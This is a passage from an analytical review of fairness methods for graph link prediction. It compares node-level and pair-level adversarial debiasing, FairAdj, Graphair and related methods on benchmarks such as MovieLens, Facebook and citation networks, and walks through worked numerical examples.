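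Small differences between low scores don't mean much either. Wu and colleagues' method lowered the AUC for gender to 0.504, compared with 0.518 for Bose and Hamilton's method trained against gender alone. They tested the probe on a fifth of MovieLens's 6,040 users, or about 1,200 people, 30% of them women. With that sample, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.02, so the two results are indistinguishable.

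The same shortage of examples affects the adversary. Wu and colleagues found that their results for occupation varied a lot. They suggest that 6,040 users, spread unevenly over 21 occupations, are too few to train an adversary well. Even if the users were spread evenly, each occupation would have fewer than 300.

Wrong labels hide part of the leak. In the earlier example for Dai and Wang's method, where $N$ and $S$ are the true northern and southern distributions of embeddings, the difference between the two labelled groups is

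$$(0.8N+0.2S)-(0.3N+0.7S)=0.5\,(N-S).$$

The adversary is trained on estimated attributes, and the groups labelled this way differ by only half as much as the real groups. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes Dai and Wang's theory as guaranteeing parity given the estimated attributes, which it does if the labelled groups become completely indistinguishable. But if training stops when the labelled groups are 0.1 apart, the real groups are 0.2 apart. A probe tested on the same labels would also underestimate the leak by a factor of two.

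Elazar and Goldberg's race labels were also guesses, made by an earlier project from each tweet's words and its author's location. Their probes may therefore have recovered dialect as much as race.

### Unstable training

Liao and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty to the fact that an ordinary adversary measures the total variation distance between the groups' embeddings. Suppose every woman's embedding is 0 and every man's is $t$. A perfect classifier can separate them however small $t$ is, so the distance stays at 1 until $t$ reaches zero, when it drops to 0. The encoder therefore gets no reward for moving the groups closer together until they coincide.

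The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that one group's embeddings would have to move to match the other's. In this example it equals $t$, so it falls steadily as the groups move closer together. To estimate it, Liao and colleagues replaced the classifier with an adversary that assigns each embedding a number and is trained to maximize the difference between the groups' average numbers. They limited the adversary's weights so that it couldn't increase this difference just by scaling up its numbers.

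On the citation network Cora, this version trained more steadily than the ordinary adversary and hid more of the attribute. On MovieLens, at a weight of 0.5, it left less gender information than the ordinary adversary when used with one encoder (an AUC of 0.605 compared with 0.642) but more when used with another (0.715 compared with 0.680). Liao and colleagues also report that training on MovieLens became less stable at weights above 10.

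Training instability was still a research problem in 2025. In *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied methods in which a generator masks node features that reveal the attribute, while an adversary checks the result. They attribute the instability to uncertainty in the generated masks and to the conflict between fairness and accuracy. If the masks change between training steps, so does the input to the graph neural network.

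Their method, SFG, limits how much the network can magnify such changes. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, but often a loose one. For example, one layer might double the first entry of a two-entry vector and halve the second, and the next might do the reverse. Each can magnify a change by 2, so the bound is 4, but together the layers leave every vector unchanged. Chen and colleagues derive a tighter bound and adjust the weights in blocks during training to stay within it.

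SFG's other component deals with nodes that the model overfits when it is trained for fairness. According to the slides for *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* (2025), the training objective counts only nodes whose loss is above a threshold.

Chen and colleagues report that SFG was stable on three real-world datasets and outperformed other adversarial methods in both fairness and accuracy. It is less clear whether it would help with links, since *FairProp* lists adversarial masking among the approaches to node classification. Even stable training can settle on embeddings that still reveal the attribute.

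The fairness gap can vary between runs by as much as its average size. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) reports repeated runs of FairVGNN, one of the masking methods, on node classification in Pokec. The average fairness gaps were between 1.1 and 1.9 percentage points, with a spread of 0.7 to 1.1 points across runs, so one run could easily look twice as fair as the next. The choice of when to stop training can also affect the result. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) found that the early-stopping rule often changed the measured fairness on knowledge graphs, more than on other kinds of data.

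### What the neighbours reveal

On a graph, a person's attribute can also be predicted from the embeddings of nearby nodes. Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary graph neural network on MovieLens, then tried to predict each user's gender from the average embedding of the films they had rated, giving more weight to higher ratings. The AUC was 0.680, almost as high as the 0.704 from the user's own embedding. It fell to 0.581 with the embeddings of other users who had rated those films, who are two steps away, and to 0.513 at three steps.

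Bose and Hamilton did not apply their adversaries to the film embeddings, because films have no gender. Even if the adversaries had made every user's embedding perfectly invariant to gender, the list of films each user rated would have revealed as much about gender as before.

In a homophilous friendship network, weak traces of an attribute can be combined across friends' embeddings to predict it more accurately. Suppose a probe predicts each person's gender correctly 55% of the time, and 70% of a woman's friends are women. The probe labels any one friend a woman with probability 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.52. If she has 100 friends and the errors are independent, a majority vote over the probe's predictions for them identifies her gender about 66% of the time, compared with 55% from her own embedding.

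Liao and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker sees a neighbour's embedding but not the target's. On MovieLens, these attacks worked clearly better than chance without adversarial training. Training against them reduced their success, but at low weights it protected less against attacks on the user's own embedding. Higher weights protected against both. Wu and colleagues instead combined an adversary on the user's embedding with one on the average of the neighbours' embeddings.

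Wu and colleagues argue that a leak through the neighbours may make predictions unfair, but this can't happen in their model if the user's embedding is exactly invariant. The model predicts a rating from the dot product of one user's embedding and one film's, so the predicted ratings can't favour either gender, however much viewing histories reveal. The leak does matter if the system averages over neighbours again after the adversary's check, because that puts the neighbours' information back into the user's embedding. It also matters for privacy, the main concern of Liao and colleagues, who had in mind an eavesdropper intercepting embeddings on their way to a server.

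### How a small leak grows in a score

Suppose adversarial training has brought the average embeddings of women and men to within 0.1 of each other, and these averages differ along only one direction. If a film's embedding has a component of 10 in that direction, the dot product multiplies the difference by 10, so the film's average score differs by 1.0 between women and men. If all women score 1 and all men score 0, the sigmoid converts these scores to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.50.

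More generally, if a scorer's output changes by at most $C$ for each unit of distance between embeddings, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' embeddings, the groups' average scores can differ by up to $CW$. The same product appears in Liao and colleagues' theorem on the tradeoff between accuracy and concealment. For a dot product with a fixed film, $C$ is the length of the film's embedding. If the adversary checks only user embeddings, its loss doesn't keep that length small.

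This doesn't contradict the earlier result that a small total variation distance guarantees a small gap in predicted probabilities, because a difference of 0.1 can reveal a little or a lot about the attribute, depending on how much the embeddings vary. If they are normally distributed along this direction with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the groups overlap almost completely and a probe's AUC is only 0.53. If the site then recommends the film to everyone who scores above the midpoint between the two averages, it reaches 52% of women and 48% of men.

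If the standard deviation is 0.05, the probe's AUC is 0.92, and the same rule reaches 84% of women and 16% of men. The average scores differ by 1.0 in both cases.

An adversary with limited weights could barely detect the second leak. If its output can change by at most 1 per unit of distance between embeddings, its average predicted probability that an embedding belongs to a woman is at best about 0.51 for women and 0.49 for men. Its loss is only slightly lower than with random guessing, so removing the remaining difference would barely improve the encoder's objective. The link scorer has no such limit and magnifies the difference tenfold.

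## What have experiments found when node-level adversaries are judged on links?

Node-level adversaries can shrink the gap between same-group and cross-group links, sometimes almost to nothing, but in the published tests they usually also make the predicted links much less accurate. Only a handful of such tests exist, and nearly all come from researchers who used an adversary as a baseline for their own method, so they may have tuned the adversary less carefully.

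### Small gaps at a high price

Li and colleagues (2021) reported the result most favourable to adversaries. They used three friendship networks (Oklahoma97, UNC28 and a smaller one from Facebook) and three citation networks. Their encoder was a two-layer graph neural network, and their scorer was a dot product followed by a sigmoid. They compared a version that had a node-level adversary to their own method, FairAdj, which changes the weights of existing links.

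The adversary could make the parity gap arbitrarily small, so node-level adversaries can produce fair links, at least if fairness means equal average scores. FairAdj could not shrink the gap this far. On UNC28, it lowered the gap from 2.2 to 1.5 percentage points, and four times as many fairness steps per round brought no further improvement. Li and colleagues had expected such a limit because FairAdj is not allowed to add links to the graph.

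For the same gap, though, the adversary reduced accuracy more than FairAdj did, and its results varied more between train/test splits. Li and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the adversary's objective, which only matches the two groups' embeddings overall. Its loss doesn't depend on which women end up near which men, so two people who have nothing to do with each other may get similar vectors and a high link score. FairAdj instead brings the groups together along existing links.

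Similar average scores may also hide larger differences. For the ordinary model on UNC28, the average scores of same-gender and cross-gender pairs were 2.2 points apart. Li and colleagues also compared the shares of true links that the model missed in each group, at whichever threshold made the difference largest, as the ICLR Blog Track commentary explains. That difference was 7.6 points. None of their seven measures of accuracy and fairness is a probe, so the results don't show how much of the attribute was still readable from the embeddings when the parity gap was small.

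*DeBayes*, by Buyl and De Bie, includes probes and tests Bose and Hamilton's method on two networks, with a dot product as the scorer. The first network links 3,980 machine-learning and data-mining researchers who have written papers together, with continent as the sensitive attribute. The second links MovieLens-100k users to the films they rated, with the users' gender, age and occupation as sensitive attributes. Buyl and De Bie's own method uses no adversary because a prior accounts for homophily during training.

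Buyl and De Bie tested whether logistic regression, which is linear, and a nonlinear support vector machine could predict the attributes from the embeddings. The adversary hid the attributes, even continent, well from both. When given enough weight, it also improved all three of their link measures: the largest difference between pair types in average predicted probability, the same difference among true links, and how unevenly the pair types appeared among the top recommendations. But AUC fell sharply for fairly mild gains in fairness. Buyl and De Bie suspect that the adversarial term makes training unstable.

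The nonlinear probe could still easily predict continent from the embeddings made by the paper's own method, yet the method's link predictions became fairer on all three measures and kept most of their accuracy. The embeddings that hid continent best did not give the best combination of fairness and accuracy.

The two kinds of fairness also diverged under a third method, FairWalk, which changes the random walks of node2vec so that they visit under-represented groups more often. On MovieLens-100k, FairWalk made gender easier to infer from the embeddings but reduced the difference between women and men in average predicted link probability, although that difference grew among true links.

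### When the probe is at chance and a gap remains

On MovieLens-100k, both the adversary and DeBayes brought probes for gender close to chance. Yet the predicted links were still clearly less fair than links scored at random. This seems to fit what critics of node-level adversaries would expect, which is that links can remain unequal even after gender is removed from the embeddings.

The test set may partly explain this result. It contained a fifth of the links and an equal number of non-links, so its pairs were not a random sample of all pairs. Suppose half the users are women, but men give two thirds of the ratings. If the non-links are random, 57% of the men's test pairs are real links, compared with 40% of the women's. A model that gives real links an average score of 0.8 and non-links 0.2, for women and men alike, would score men's test pairs 0.10 higher on average than women's. Over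 all possible pairs, about 6% of which are links in this dataset, the gap would be under 0.03.

The probes may also have missed a small leak, since MovieLens-100k has only 943 users and Buyl and De Bie tested each probe on a fifth of them. They note, too, that the gaps were already quite low without any safeguard. I think this result is only weak evidence that hiding gender fails.

### Does the gap follow the leak?

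Buyl and De Bie (2021) published the most useful numbers on this question in *The KL-Divergence between a Graph Model and its Fair I-Projection*. They ran Bose and Hamilton's method at several adversary weights and measured both the leak and the link gaps at each weight. This time they weighted the non-links in the test set more heavily to restore the proportions of the full network.

The experiments used a network of 1,222 political blogs, MovieLens-100k with users in seven age groups, and a Facebook network of 3,955 people with gender as the attribute. The scorer was again a dot product, and the probe was logistic regression. Both gaps in the table are differences between subgroups in average predicted probability. On MovieLens, a pair's type depends only on the user's age group. The figures are averages over ten runs.

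| Network and attribute | Adversary weight | Link AUC | Probe AUC | Parity gap | Gap among true links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs, party | 0 | 0.938 | 0.977 | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Blogs, party | 10 | 0.920 | 0.940 | 0.106 | 0.228 |
| Blogs, party | 100 | 0.789 | 0.859 | 0.058 | 0.096 |
| Blogs, party | 1,000 | 0.544 | 0.595 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| MovieLens, age | 0 | 0.916 | 0.631 | 0.045 | 0.021 |
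| MovieLens, age | 100 | 0.915 | 0.681 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| MovieLens, age | 1,000 | 0.772 | 0.547 | 0.022 | 0.040 |
| Facebook, gender | 0 | 0.981 | 0.601 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Facebook, gender | 100 | 0.985 | 0.617 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Facebook, gender | 1,000 | 0.904 | 0.586 | 0.011 | 0.024 |

On the blog network, the leak and the parity gap fall together, as the theory predicts, but accuracy falls too. At a weight of 1,000, the model ranks a real link above a non-link only 54% of the time, which is close to random guessing, and random guessing would also produce small gaps. We can't tell from these rows whether the gap shrank because the embeddings lost information about party or because they lost nearly all information.

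The ICLR Blog Track commentary objects to counting lost accuracy simply as a downside of fairness, because the test links come from the same biased network. That objection is reasonable in general, but it doesn't justify the adversary's results here. Buyl and De Bie also tested a model without embeddings that uses only the number of links each blog has. Its AUC was 0.927 and its parity gap was 0.004, so near-parity was compatible with high accuracy on this test set. The adversary fell far short of achieving both.

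The Facebook network comes closest to the problem of suggesting people to each other without favouring one pairing of genders, and the adversary did not help there. At a weight of 100, it changed neither the leak nor the gaps. At 1,000, it damaged accuracy, and the probe still did about as well as before. Both gaps grew slightly, but only by about as much as results vary between runs.

A parity gap of 0.009 can be a large relative difference when links are rare, and only 1.1% of the pairs in this network are friends. In Oklahoma97, the 73% difference in friendship rates is an absolute difference of only 0.008.

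A model can also shrink its parity gap just by making all its predictions more alike. Buyl and De Bie give the example of a model that scores favoured pairs 0.9 and other pairs 0.5. Rescaling the scores to 0.6 and 0.5 cuts the gap from 0.4 to 0.1, but every favoured pair still ranks above every other pair. Buyl and De Bie therefore added a measure based on ranks. For each pair type, they computed the probability that a random pair of that type scores higher than a random pair of any other type, and they reported the highest of these probabilities. This measure is 0.5 if the scores don't depend on pair type.

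On Facebook, the rank measure was 0.529 without the adversary and 0.532 with an adversary weight of 1,000. On the blog network, a weight of 10 lowered the parity gap from 0.145 to 0.106 but left the rank measure at about 0.67, so some of the improvement in parity may have come from compressed scores.

The MovieLens results are less consistent. With an adversary weight of 100, age was easier to predict from the embeddings than with no adversary. Raising the weight to 1,000 nearly eliminated this leakage and halved the parity gap, but almost doubled the gap among true links.

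The 2021 results also conflict somewhat with those from 2020. In *DeBayes*, a weight of 100 was enough to make the adversarial model much less accurate than its rivals, but in 2021 the same weight made no difference to accuracy on the same ratings. The earlier test trained against gender, age and occupation together, and the later one against age alone, which may explain part of the difference. Buyl and De Bie also did little tuning in 2021, because they wanted to show the effect of their own method rather than find the best predictor. Either way, results from a single adversary weight are weak evidence of what the method can do.

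### Fair links from revealing embeddings

Buyl and De Bie's 2021 method acts on the predictions instead of the embeddings. At each training step, it finds the model closest to the current one among all models that give every pair type the same average probability, and adds the distance between the two to the loss. A second version equalises the averages among true links only.

This penalty made predicted links much fairer, but the attribute could still be predicted. Without the penalty, a graph neural network on the blog network had a parity gap of 0.118 and a gap among true links of 0.346. The second version of the penalty reduced both gaps to 0.014, while link-prediction AUC fell only from 0.891 to 0.865. A probe could still separate Democratic from Republican blogs with an AUC of 0.972.

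In some cases the probe predicted gender or age from the embeddings better than before. On Facebook, the second version reduced the gap among true links in a simple dot-product model from 0.015 to 0.005 with no loss of accuracy, but the probe's AUC for gender rose from 0.630 to 0.769. On MovieLens, the same change reduced the gap from 0.035 to 0.010, and the probe's AUC for age rose from 0.657 to 0.697.

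This makes sense if the model uses the attribute to correct itself. Suppose a model finds a smaller share of the films rated by users over 50 than of those rated by younger users. It can equalise the two shares by raising older users' scores, but then their embeddings have to record something older users have in common, which an adversary would penalise.

For the version that equalises all pair types, used with the dot-product model, the probe's AUC was exactly 0.500 in all ten runs on both the blog network and Facebook. Buyl and De Bie attribute scores like this to the probe's tuning, which set the penalty so high that the probe's predictions did not depend on the embeddings.

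With two equally large groups, equal average dot products require equal group means, which leave a linear probe with nothing to learn. This may partly explain the pattern, but it can't be the full explanation, because the graph neural network used the same scorer and reached a parity gap of 0.002 on the blog network while a linear probe still achieved an AUC of 0.825.

So an embedding that reveals the attribute is poor evidence of unfair links. These tables don't include the opposite case, in which an adversary removes the attribute but a large gap remains. *DeBayes* embeddings come close on MovieLens, where they lowered the probe's AUC for age from 0.547 to 0.524 compared with the same model trained without debiasing, while the parity gap rose from 0.046 to 0.062. But that model also uses each user's number of ratings to predict links, so its embeddings aren't the only possible source of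 the gap.

### An adversary inside a graph neural network

In Buyl and De Bie's tests, Bose and Hamilton's method used a lookup table. In 2024, Kose and Shen tested an adversary with a one-layer graph neural network as the encoder and an inner product as the scorer. They trained the adversary to guess the attributes of the nodes in the pairs whose links the model was learning to predict.

Two of the networks are citation networks, where the attribute is a paper's subject. The other two link Amazon products that customers often buy together, and the attribute is the product category. The gaps are differences between same-group and cross-group pairs, in percentage points, averaged over five random splits.

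| Network | Link AUC, ordinary | Link AUC, adversary | Parity gap, ordinary | Parity gap, adversary | Gap among true links, ordinary | Gap among true links, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.944 | 0.878 | 27.0 | 24.3 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| Citeseer | 0.962 | 0.935 | 27.4 | 14.0 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Amazon Photo | 0.970 | 0.962 | 32.7 | 29.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Amazon Computer | 0.961 | 0.956 | 23.7 | 22.7 | 5.5 | 4.7 |

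The adversary halved the parity gap on Citeseer but reduced it by a tenth or less on the other three networks. It mainly affected the gap among true links on Cora and the parity gap on Citeseer, and there is no obvious explanation for the difference.

This is a much weaker result than Li and colleagues', but the two are compatible. Li and colleagues varied the adversary's weight and found that the gap could be made arbitrarily small if accuracy was allowed to fall. Kose and Shen report one result per network, and in most of them accuracy stayed high. Both papers found the adversary unstable. On Citeseer, the standard deviation of the parity gap across splits was 10.4 points with the adversary and 1.2 without it. On Cora, it was 6.4 with the adversary and 1.4 without it.

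Kose and Shen also used an adversary while training a program that generates artificial graphs. They trained link predictors on the artificial graphs and tested them on the real ones. For Cora, the adversary reduced the parity gap from 35.7 to 16.4 points, and AUC fell from 0.873 to 0.837. For Amazon Photo, the gap fell only from 33.5 to 29.2 points. The adversary's benefit again differed greatly between networks, and on Cora the results varied widely between the generated graphs.

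Kose and Shen report no probe results alongside these gaps, so the adversary may have failed to hide the attribute, or it may have hidden it without making the links much fairer. The Amazon results look more like the first case. Product category must be closely tied to what people buy together, so hiding it would probably have lowered the model's accuracy, which hardly changed.

### Graphair and an impossible pair of numbers

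Graphair combines an adversary with a network that edits the graph. Thijmen Nijdam and colleagues extended it to link prediction in *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations*, using three citation networks with each paper's subject as the sensitive attribute. They gave the adversary one output for each subject. They scored each pair of papers by multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry and feeding the result to a trained classifier.

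They compared Graphair with FairAdj and with FairDrop, which randomly leaves out links during training to counteract homophily. The table shows the longer-trained version of FairAdj and the one of FairDrop that uses a graph convolutional network. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Network | Method | Link AUC | Parity gap, mixed | Parity gap, subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | FairAdj | 0.812 | 26.0 | 56.5 |
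| Citeseer | FairDrop | 0.971 | 46.7 | 68.9 |
| Citeseer | Graphair | 0.869 | 40.5 | 2.9 |
| Cora | FairAdj | 0.789 | 29.3 | 83.3 |
| Cora | FairDrop | 0.970 | 58.2 | 93.6 |
| Cora | Graphair | 0.833 | 38.7 | 37.9 |
| PubMed | FairAdj | 0.837 | 37.2 | 53.4 |
| PubMed | FairDrop | 0.974 | 44.2 | 54.1 |
| PubMed | Graphair | 0.898 | 37.6 | 36.4 |

Nijdam and colleagues conclude that Graphair balances fairness and accuracy about as well as competing methods for mixed grouping, and better for subgroup grouping. They suggest that the edited graphs are about equally informative for every subgroup.

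The first conclusion seems fair, but the second rests on numbers that can't be right. Mixed grouping averages the rates for the individual same-subject pair types, and does the same for cross-subject pairs. Two averages can't be further apart than the highest and lowest rates that go into them, so for the same model and the same set of pairs, the subgroup gap must be at least as large as the mixed gap. But on Citeseer, Graphair's subgroup gap is 2.9 and its mixed gap is 40.5.

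Graphair's figures on Cora and PubMed also break the rule, though only slightly. Some of FairAdj's break it too. On PubMed, the less-trained version of FairAdj has a mixed gap of 35.5 and a subgroup gap of 16.7 on the study's other fairness measure, which is the larger of the gap among true links and the gap among true non-links. The two columns may come from different models or different sets of pairs, or the program may contain an error. Until the cause is known, the claim that Graphair does especially well on subgroups has little support.

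Even if the numbers were correct, they would not show how much the adversary contributed, because Nijdam and colleagues did not test link prediction without it. Their node classification tests suggest that Graphair's other components matter a lot. On one Pokec sample, the difference between regions in the rate of positive predictions was 1.3 percentage points with the full method. It rose to 6.6 without link editing and to 5.2 without feature masking, with the adversary in place both times.

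The absolute gaps in these studies aren't comparable either. On Cora, FairAdj had a parity gap of 29 to 39 points in Nijdam and colleagues' tests but 15 points in Kose and Shen's. Nijdam and colleagues counted yes-or-no predictions, while Kose and Shen averaged predicted probabilities, and the two studies also used different models.

### The comparisons still missing

The objection to node-level adversaries is that they operate on one node at a time, while the unfairness lies in pairs of nodes. Testing this requires training a node-level and a pair-level adversary with the same encoder and scorer and equally careful tuning, which none of the studies above did.

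The experiments by Buyl and De Bie and by Kose and Shen come closest, since both compare a node-level adversary with a penalty on the predicted links. Kose and Shen used the same encoder and scorer for both methods, and the penalty did better. But the penalty acts on pairs, and it is also a fixed formula, whereas the adversary is a second network that has to adapt as the encoder changes. The wide variation between runs suggests that using a second network matters, and a pair-level adversary might well be just as unstable. In Buyl and De Bie's experiments, the two methods were also applied to different models. Without the penalty or the adversary, Buyl and De Bie's dot-product model had an AUC of 0.895 on the blog network, while Bose and Hamilton's program had 0.938.

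The other weakness is the choice of test pairs. Both of Buyl and De Bie's papers test on hidden links and a sample of unlinked pairs, and in a large network most unlinked pairs are far apart. A site that suggests friends of friends never scores those pairs. Suppose friends of friends make up 5% of both same-gender and cross-gender pairs, and the model favours same-gender pairs among them by 0.20. If it treats all other pairs equally, the parity gap over the whole network is 0.01, about what Buyl and De Bie measured on Facebook. Marey and colleagues' *k-hop Fairness* is an exception because it measures the gap separately at each distance.

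Work from 2026 has done little to isolate the adversary's effect. Marey and colleagues and Mattos and colleagues both tested Graphair, which combines an adversary with graph editing. The baselines that Oldenburg and colleagues describe in their reproduction, FairAdj and FairWalk, have no adversary. The 2021 Facebook results are still among the most direct evidence on how a plain node-level adversary affects predicted links between people, but they come from one network and one linear probe, with very little tuning.

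## Do methods that act on pairs or edges do better?

A penalty on unequal link scores has so far done better than a node-level adversary. It is much less certain that a pair-level adversary would also do better. Masrour and colleagues proposed one in 2020 as part of a method called FLIP (for "fairness-aware link prediction"). Its adversary predicts whether two people have the same gender, rather than predicting one person's gender.

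### An adversary that sees two people

FLIP trains three models together. DeepWalk produces the embeddings from random walks. A link predictor joins two embeddings end to end and feeds them to a small neural network, which outputs the probability of a link. The adversary is another small network. It takes the same two embeddings and outputs $\hat p_{uv}$, the estimated probability that both nodes belong to the same group. If $p_{uv}$ is 1 for a same-group pair and 0 for a cross-group pair, and $T$ is the set of training pairs, the adversary minimises

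$$J_{\text{adv}} = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(u,v)\in T}\Big[p_{uv}\log \hat p_{uv} + (1-p_{uv})\log(1-\hat p_{uv})\Big].$$

The other two models minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\,J_{\text{walk}} + \beta\,J_{\text{link}} - \alpha\,J_{\text{adv}},$$

where $J_{\text{walk}}$ is DeepWalk's own loss and $J_{\text{link}}$ is the usual link loss. The minus sign rewards embeddings that make the adversary fail. Masrour and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and $\beta$ to 0.2, and they trained the adversary on every other batch.

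They measured fairness by modularity. For a network with $m$ links, in which $A_{uv}$ is 1 if $u$ and $v$ are linked and $d_u$ is the number of links that $u$ has, modularity is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{u,v}\Big(A_{uv} - \frac{d_u d_v}{2m}\Big)\mathbf{1}_{a_u=a_v}.$$

This is the share of links that join people of the same group, minus the share we would expect if somebody rewired the network at random but left everyone with as many links as before. The fairness score, called modred, is the relative reduction in modularity:

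$$\text{modred} = \frac{Q_{\text{true}} - Q_{\text{pred}}}{Q_{\text{true}}}.$$

A model scores 0 if its predicted network is as segregated as the real one, and 1 if same-group links are as common as expected by chance. A negative score means the predicted network is more segregated than the real one.

Modred can give a very different result from the dyadic parity gap. In the made-up network of four women and four men, 8 of the 12 true links (0.67) are within a gender. Women hold 10 of the 24 link-ends, so the share expected by chance is (10/24)² + (14/24)², or 0.51, and the modularity is 0.15. Of the 10 predicted links, 6 (0.60) are within a gender. Women hold 6 of their 20 link-ends, so the share expected by chance rises to 0.58 and the modularity falls to 0.02. Modred is then 0.87, close to ideal, yet the parity gap is 0.25 and the model misses three of the four real links between women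 and men. The many links between men add little to the modularity because the model gives men more links overall, which makes links between men more likely by chance.

Masrour and colleagues tested FLIP on three friendship networks with gender as the sensitive attribute: the Dutch school class (26 pupils), a Facebook network (1,034 people) and a Google+ network (4,938 people). They hid 80% of the links, far more than is usual. Their baselines were DeepWalk without an adversary and three formulas based on nodes' neighbours or numbers of links. They also corrected each baseline's predictions separately with a standard procedure for equalised odds and with a greedy procedure that calculates how much each prediction adds to modularity and reverses the worst 3%.

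| Method | Dutch class: AUC | Dutch class: modred | Facebook: AUC | Facebook: modred | Google+: AUC | Google+: modred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | 0.529 | −0.05 | 0.951 | 0.09 | 0.771 | 0.17 |
| DeepWalk, greedy correction | 0.536 | 0.13 | 0.901 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 1.51 |
| Preferential attachment, greedy correction | 0.583 | 0.18 | 0.740 | 0.92 | 0.842 | 1.75 |
| FLIP | 0.658 | 0.36 | 0.860 | 0.35 | 0.858 | 0.21 |

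FLIP reduced modularity in all three networks, and in two of them it was also more accurate than DeepWalk. But on Facebook, the greedy correction of DeepWalk's predictions beat FLIP on both modularity and accuracy. The greedy procedure has an advantage here because it targets modularity directly, but it is also far simpler than an adversary.

Some of the highest modred scores aren't improvements. On Google+, the equalised-odds correction scored between 3.2 and 3.9, which Masrour and colleagues count as significant gains. But a score above 1 means that same-gender links have become rarer than expected by chance. At 3.2, the predicted network is skewed towards cross-gender links more than twice as strongly as the real one is skewed towards same-gender links.

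FLIP's results also don't show whether it helps to apply the adversary to pairs. FLIP differs from the DeepWalk baseline in its link predictor and in training the embeddings on links, so either change could explain part of the difference in results. Testing FLIP with a node-level adversary would show whether using pairs helps. *Fairness in Social Network Analysis* (Masrour Shalmani, 2021), the dissertation of FLIP's first author, mentions an ablation study in a supplementary file but gives none of its results.

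### Which pairs the adversary trains on

In theory, the benefit of a pair-level adversary depends on how the program picks its training pairs.

Suppose the program draws pairs uniformly at random from two groups of equal size, whose embeddings have distributions $P_0$ and $P_1$. The probability that a same-group pair has the embeddings $x$ and $y$, minus the same probability for a cross-group pair, is

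$$\tfrac12\big[P_0(x)P_0(y)+P_1(x)P_1(y)\big]-\tfrac12\big[P_0(x)P_1(y)+P_1(x)P_0(y)\big]=\tfrac12\big[P_0(x)-P_1(x)\big]\big[P_0(y)-P_1(y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is zero for all $x$ and $y$ exactly when $P_0 = P_1$, so a perfect pair-level adversary does no better than chance exactly when a perfect node-level adversary does no better than chance. Yang, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Obtaining Dyadic Fairness by Optimal Transport*, state this equivalence for independent draws and equally common groups. It requires independent draws but not equally common groups. When one group is more common, even a single member's embedding has different distributions in same-group and cross-group pairs unless $P_0 = P_1$.

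On random pairs, a pair-level adversary is just a weaker form of a node-level one, because it has a weaker signal to detect before invariance is reached. If the total variation distance between the groups is $\varepsilon$, the best node-level adversary is right with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$, and the best pair-level one with probability $(1+\varepsilon^2)/2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.2$, that is 60% compared with 52%. In the earlier model, where the encoder lowers its link loss by $0.05\,\varepsilon$ by leaking, a node-level adversary with a weight of 5 left a leak of 0.01. A pair-level adversary with the same weight would leave a leak of about 0.17. The parity gap could then be at most 0.03, so the larger leak may be acceptable if only random pairs matter.

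An adversary that trains on the pairs the site actually scores can detect bias that it would miss if it trained on all pairs. In the example of the two schools, each pupil's number is +1 or −1, and the sign that means "boy" in one school means "girl" in the other. Two schoolmates therefore have the same gender exactly when their numbers match, but over all pairs, matching numbers don't help predict whether two pupils have the same gender. If the site suggests only schoolmates, a pair-level adversary that trains on schoolmates will detect the bias and force the encoder to remove it, while a node-level adversary will still do no better than chance.

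FLIP's training pairs fall in between, since half are real links and half are random non-links, as is usual. In the two schools, all friendships are between schoolmates. Guessing "same gender" whenever the numbers match would therefore be right for every link and about half of the non-links, or about 75% of pairs overall, so FLIP's adversary would detect this bias too.

The same mix has a drawback in a homophilous network. On Google+, about 62% of links join people of the same gender, compared with 45% of non-links. An adversary that could recognise links, but had no other information about gender, would classify about 58% of FLIP's training pairs correctly, 5 percentage points more than if it always gave the same answer. Over all pairs in the network, its advantage would be only 1 point, because real links make up less than 5% of them. Parity always conflicts with accuracy to some extent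 when links are homophilous, but FLIP makes the conflict look larger by oversampling links, so training penalises embeddings for predicting links well.

It therefore seems best to train the adversary on the candidate set, with links and non-links in their natural proportions. If no classifier can distinguish same-group candidates from cross-group ones, any scorer that uses only the two embeddings will predict links for both at equal rates. The adversary can also use the scorer's other inputs, such as the number of common neighbours. The approach would also work for models like SEAL, in which a person's embedding depends on whom they are paired with, but it would not change which pairs become candidates.

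The same-or-different label has its own limitation, because it doesn't distinguish pairs of women from pairs of men. Suppose there are as many candidate pairs of women as of men, and both embeddings are 1 in every pair of women and 2 in every pair of men. Half the mixed pairs consist of two 1s and the other half of two 2s, which could happen if, for instance, women with the embedding 2 work mostly among men and have no female candidates. Two 1s are then as common among same-gender pairs as among mixed ones, so the adversary can't do better than chance. But the dot product is 1 for two women and 4 for two men. An adversary that guessed the exact pair type could detect this difference.

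### Changing how much each neighbour counts

Other methods change the graph instead of adding an adversary. FairAdj, the method that Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps every link but changes its weight when a graph neural network averages over neighbours. At the start, all of a node's neighbours count equally, and the node counts as one of its own neighbours. Training then alternates between two phases:

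1. For a number of steps, the program holds the weights on the links fixed and trains the neural network to predict links.
2. For a further $T_2$ steps, it holds the network fixed, computes the dot product for every pair of nodes, and adjusts the weights on the links to shrink the difference between the same-group and cross-group averages.

After each step in the second phase, the program moves each node's weights to the nearest values that are non-negative and sum to 1. For example, a woman might start with a weight of 0.25 each for herself, two female friends and one male friend. If a fairness step changes these to 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.55, which sum to 1.10, the program subtracts 0.025 from each, so the male friend's weight becomes 0.525. Li and colleagues found that training became numerically unstable without such constraints.

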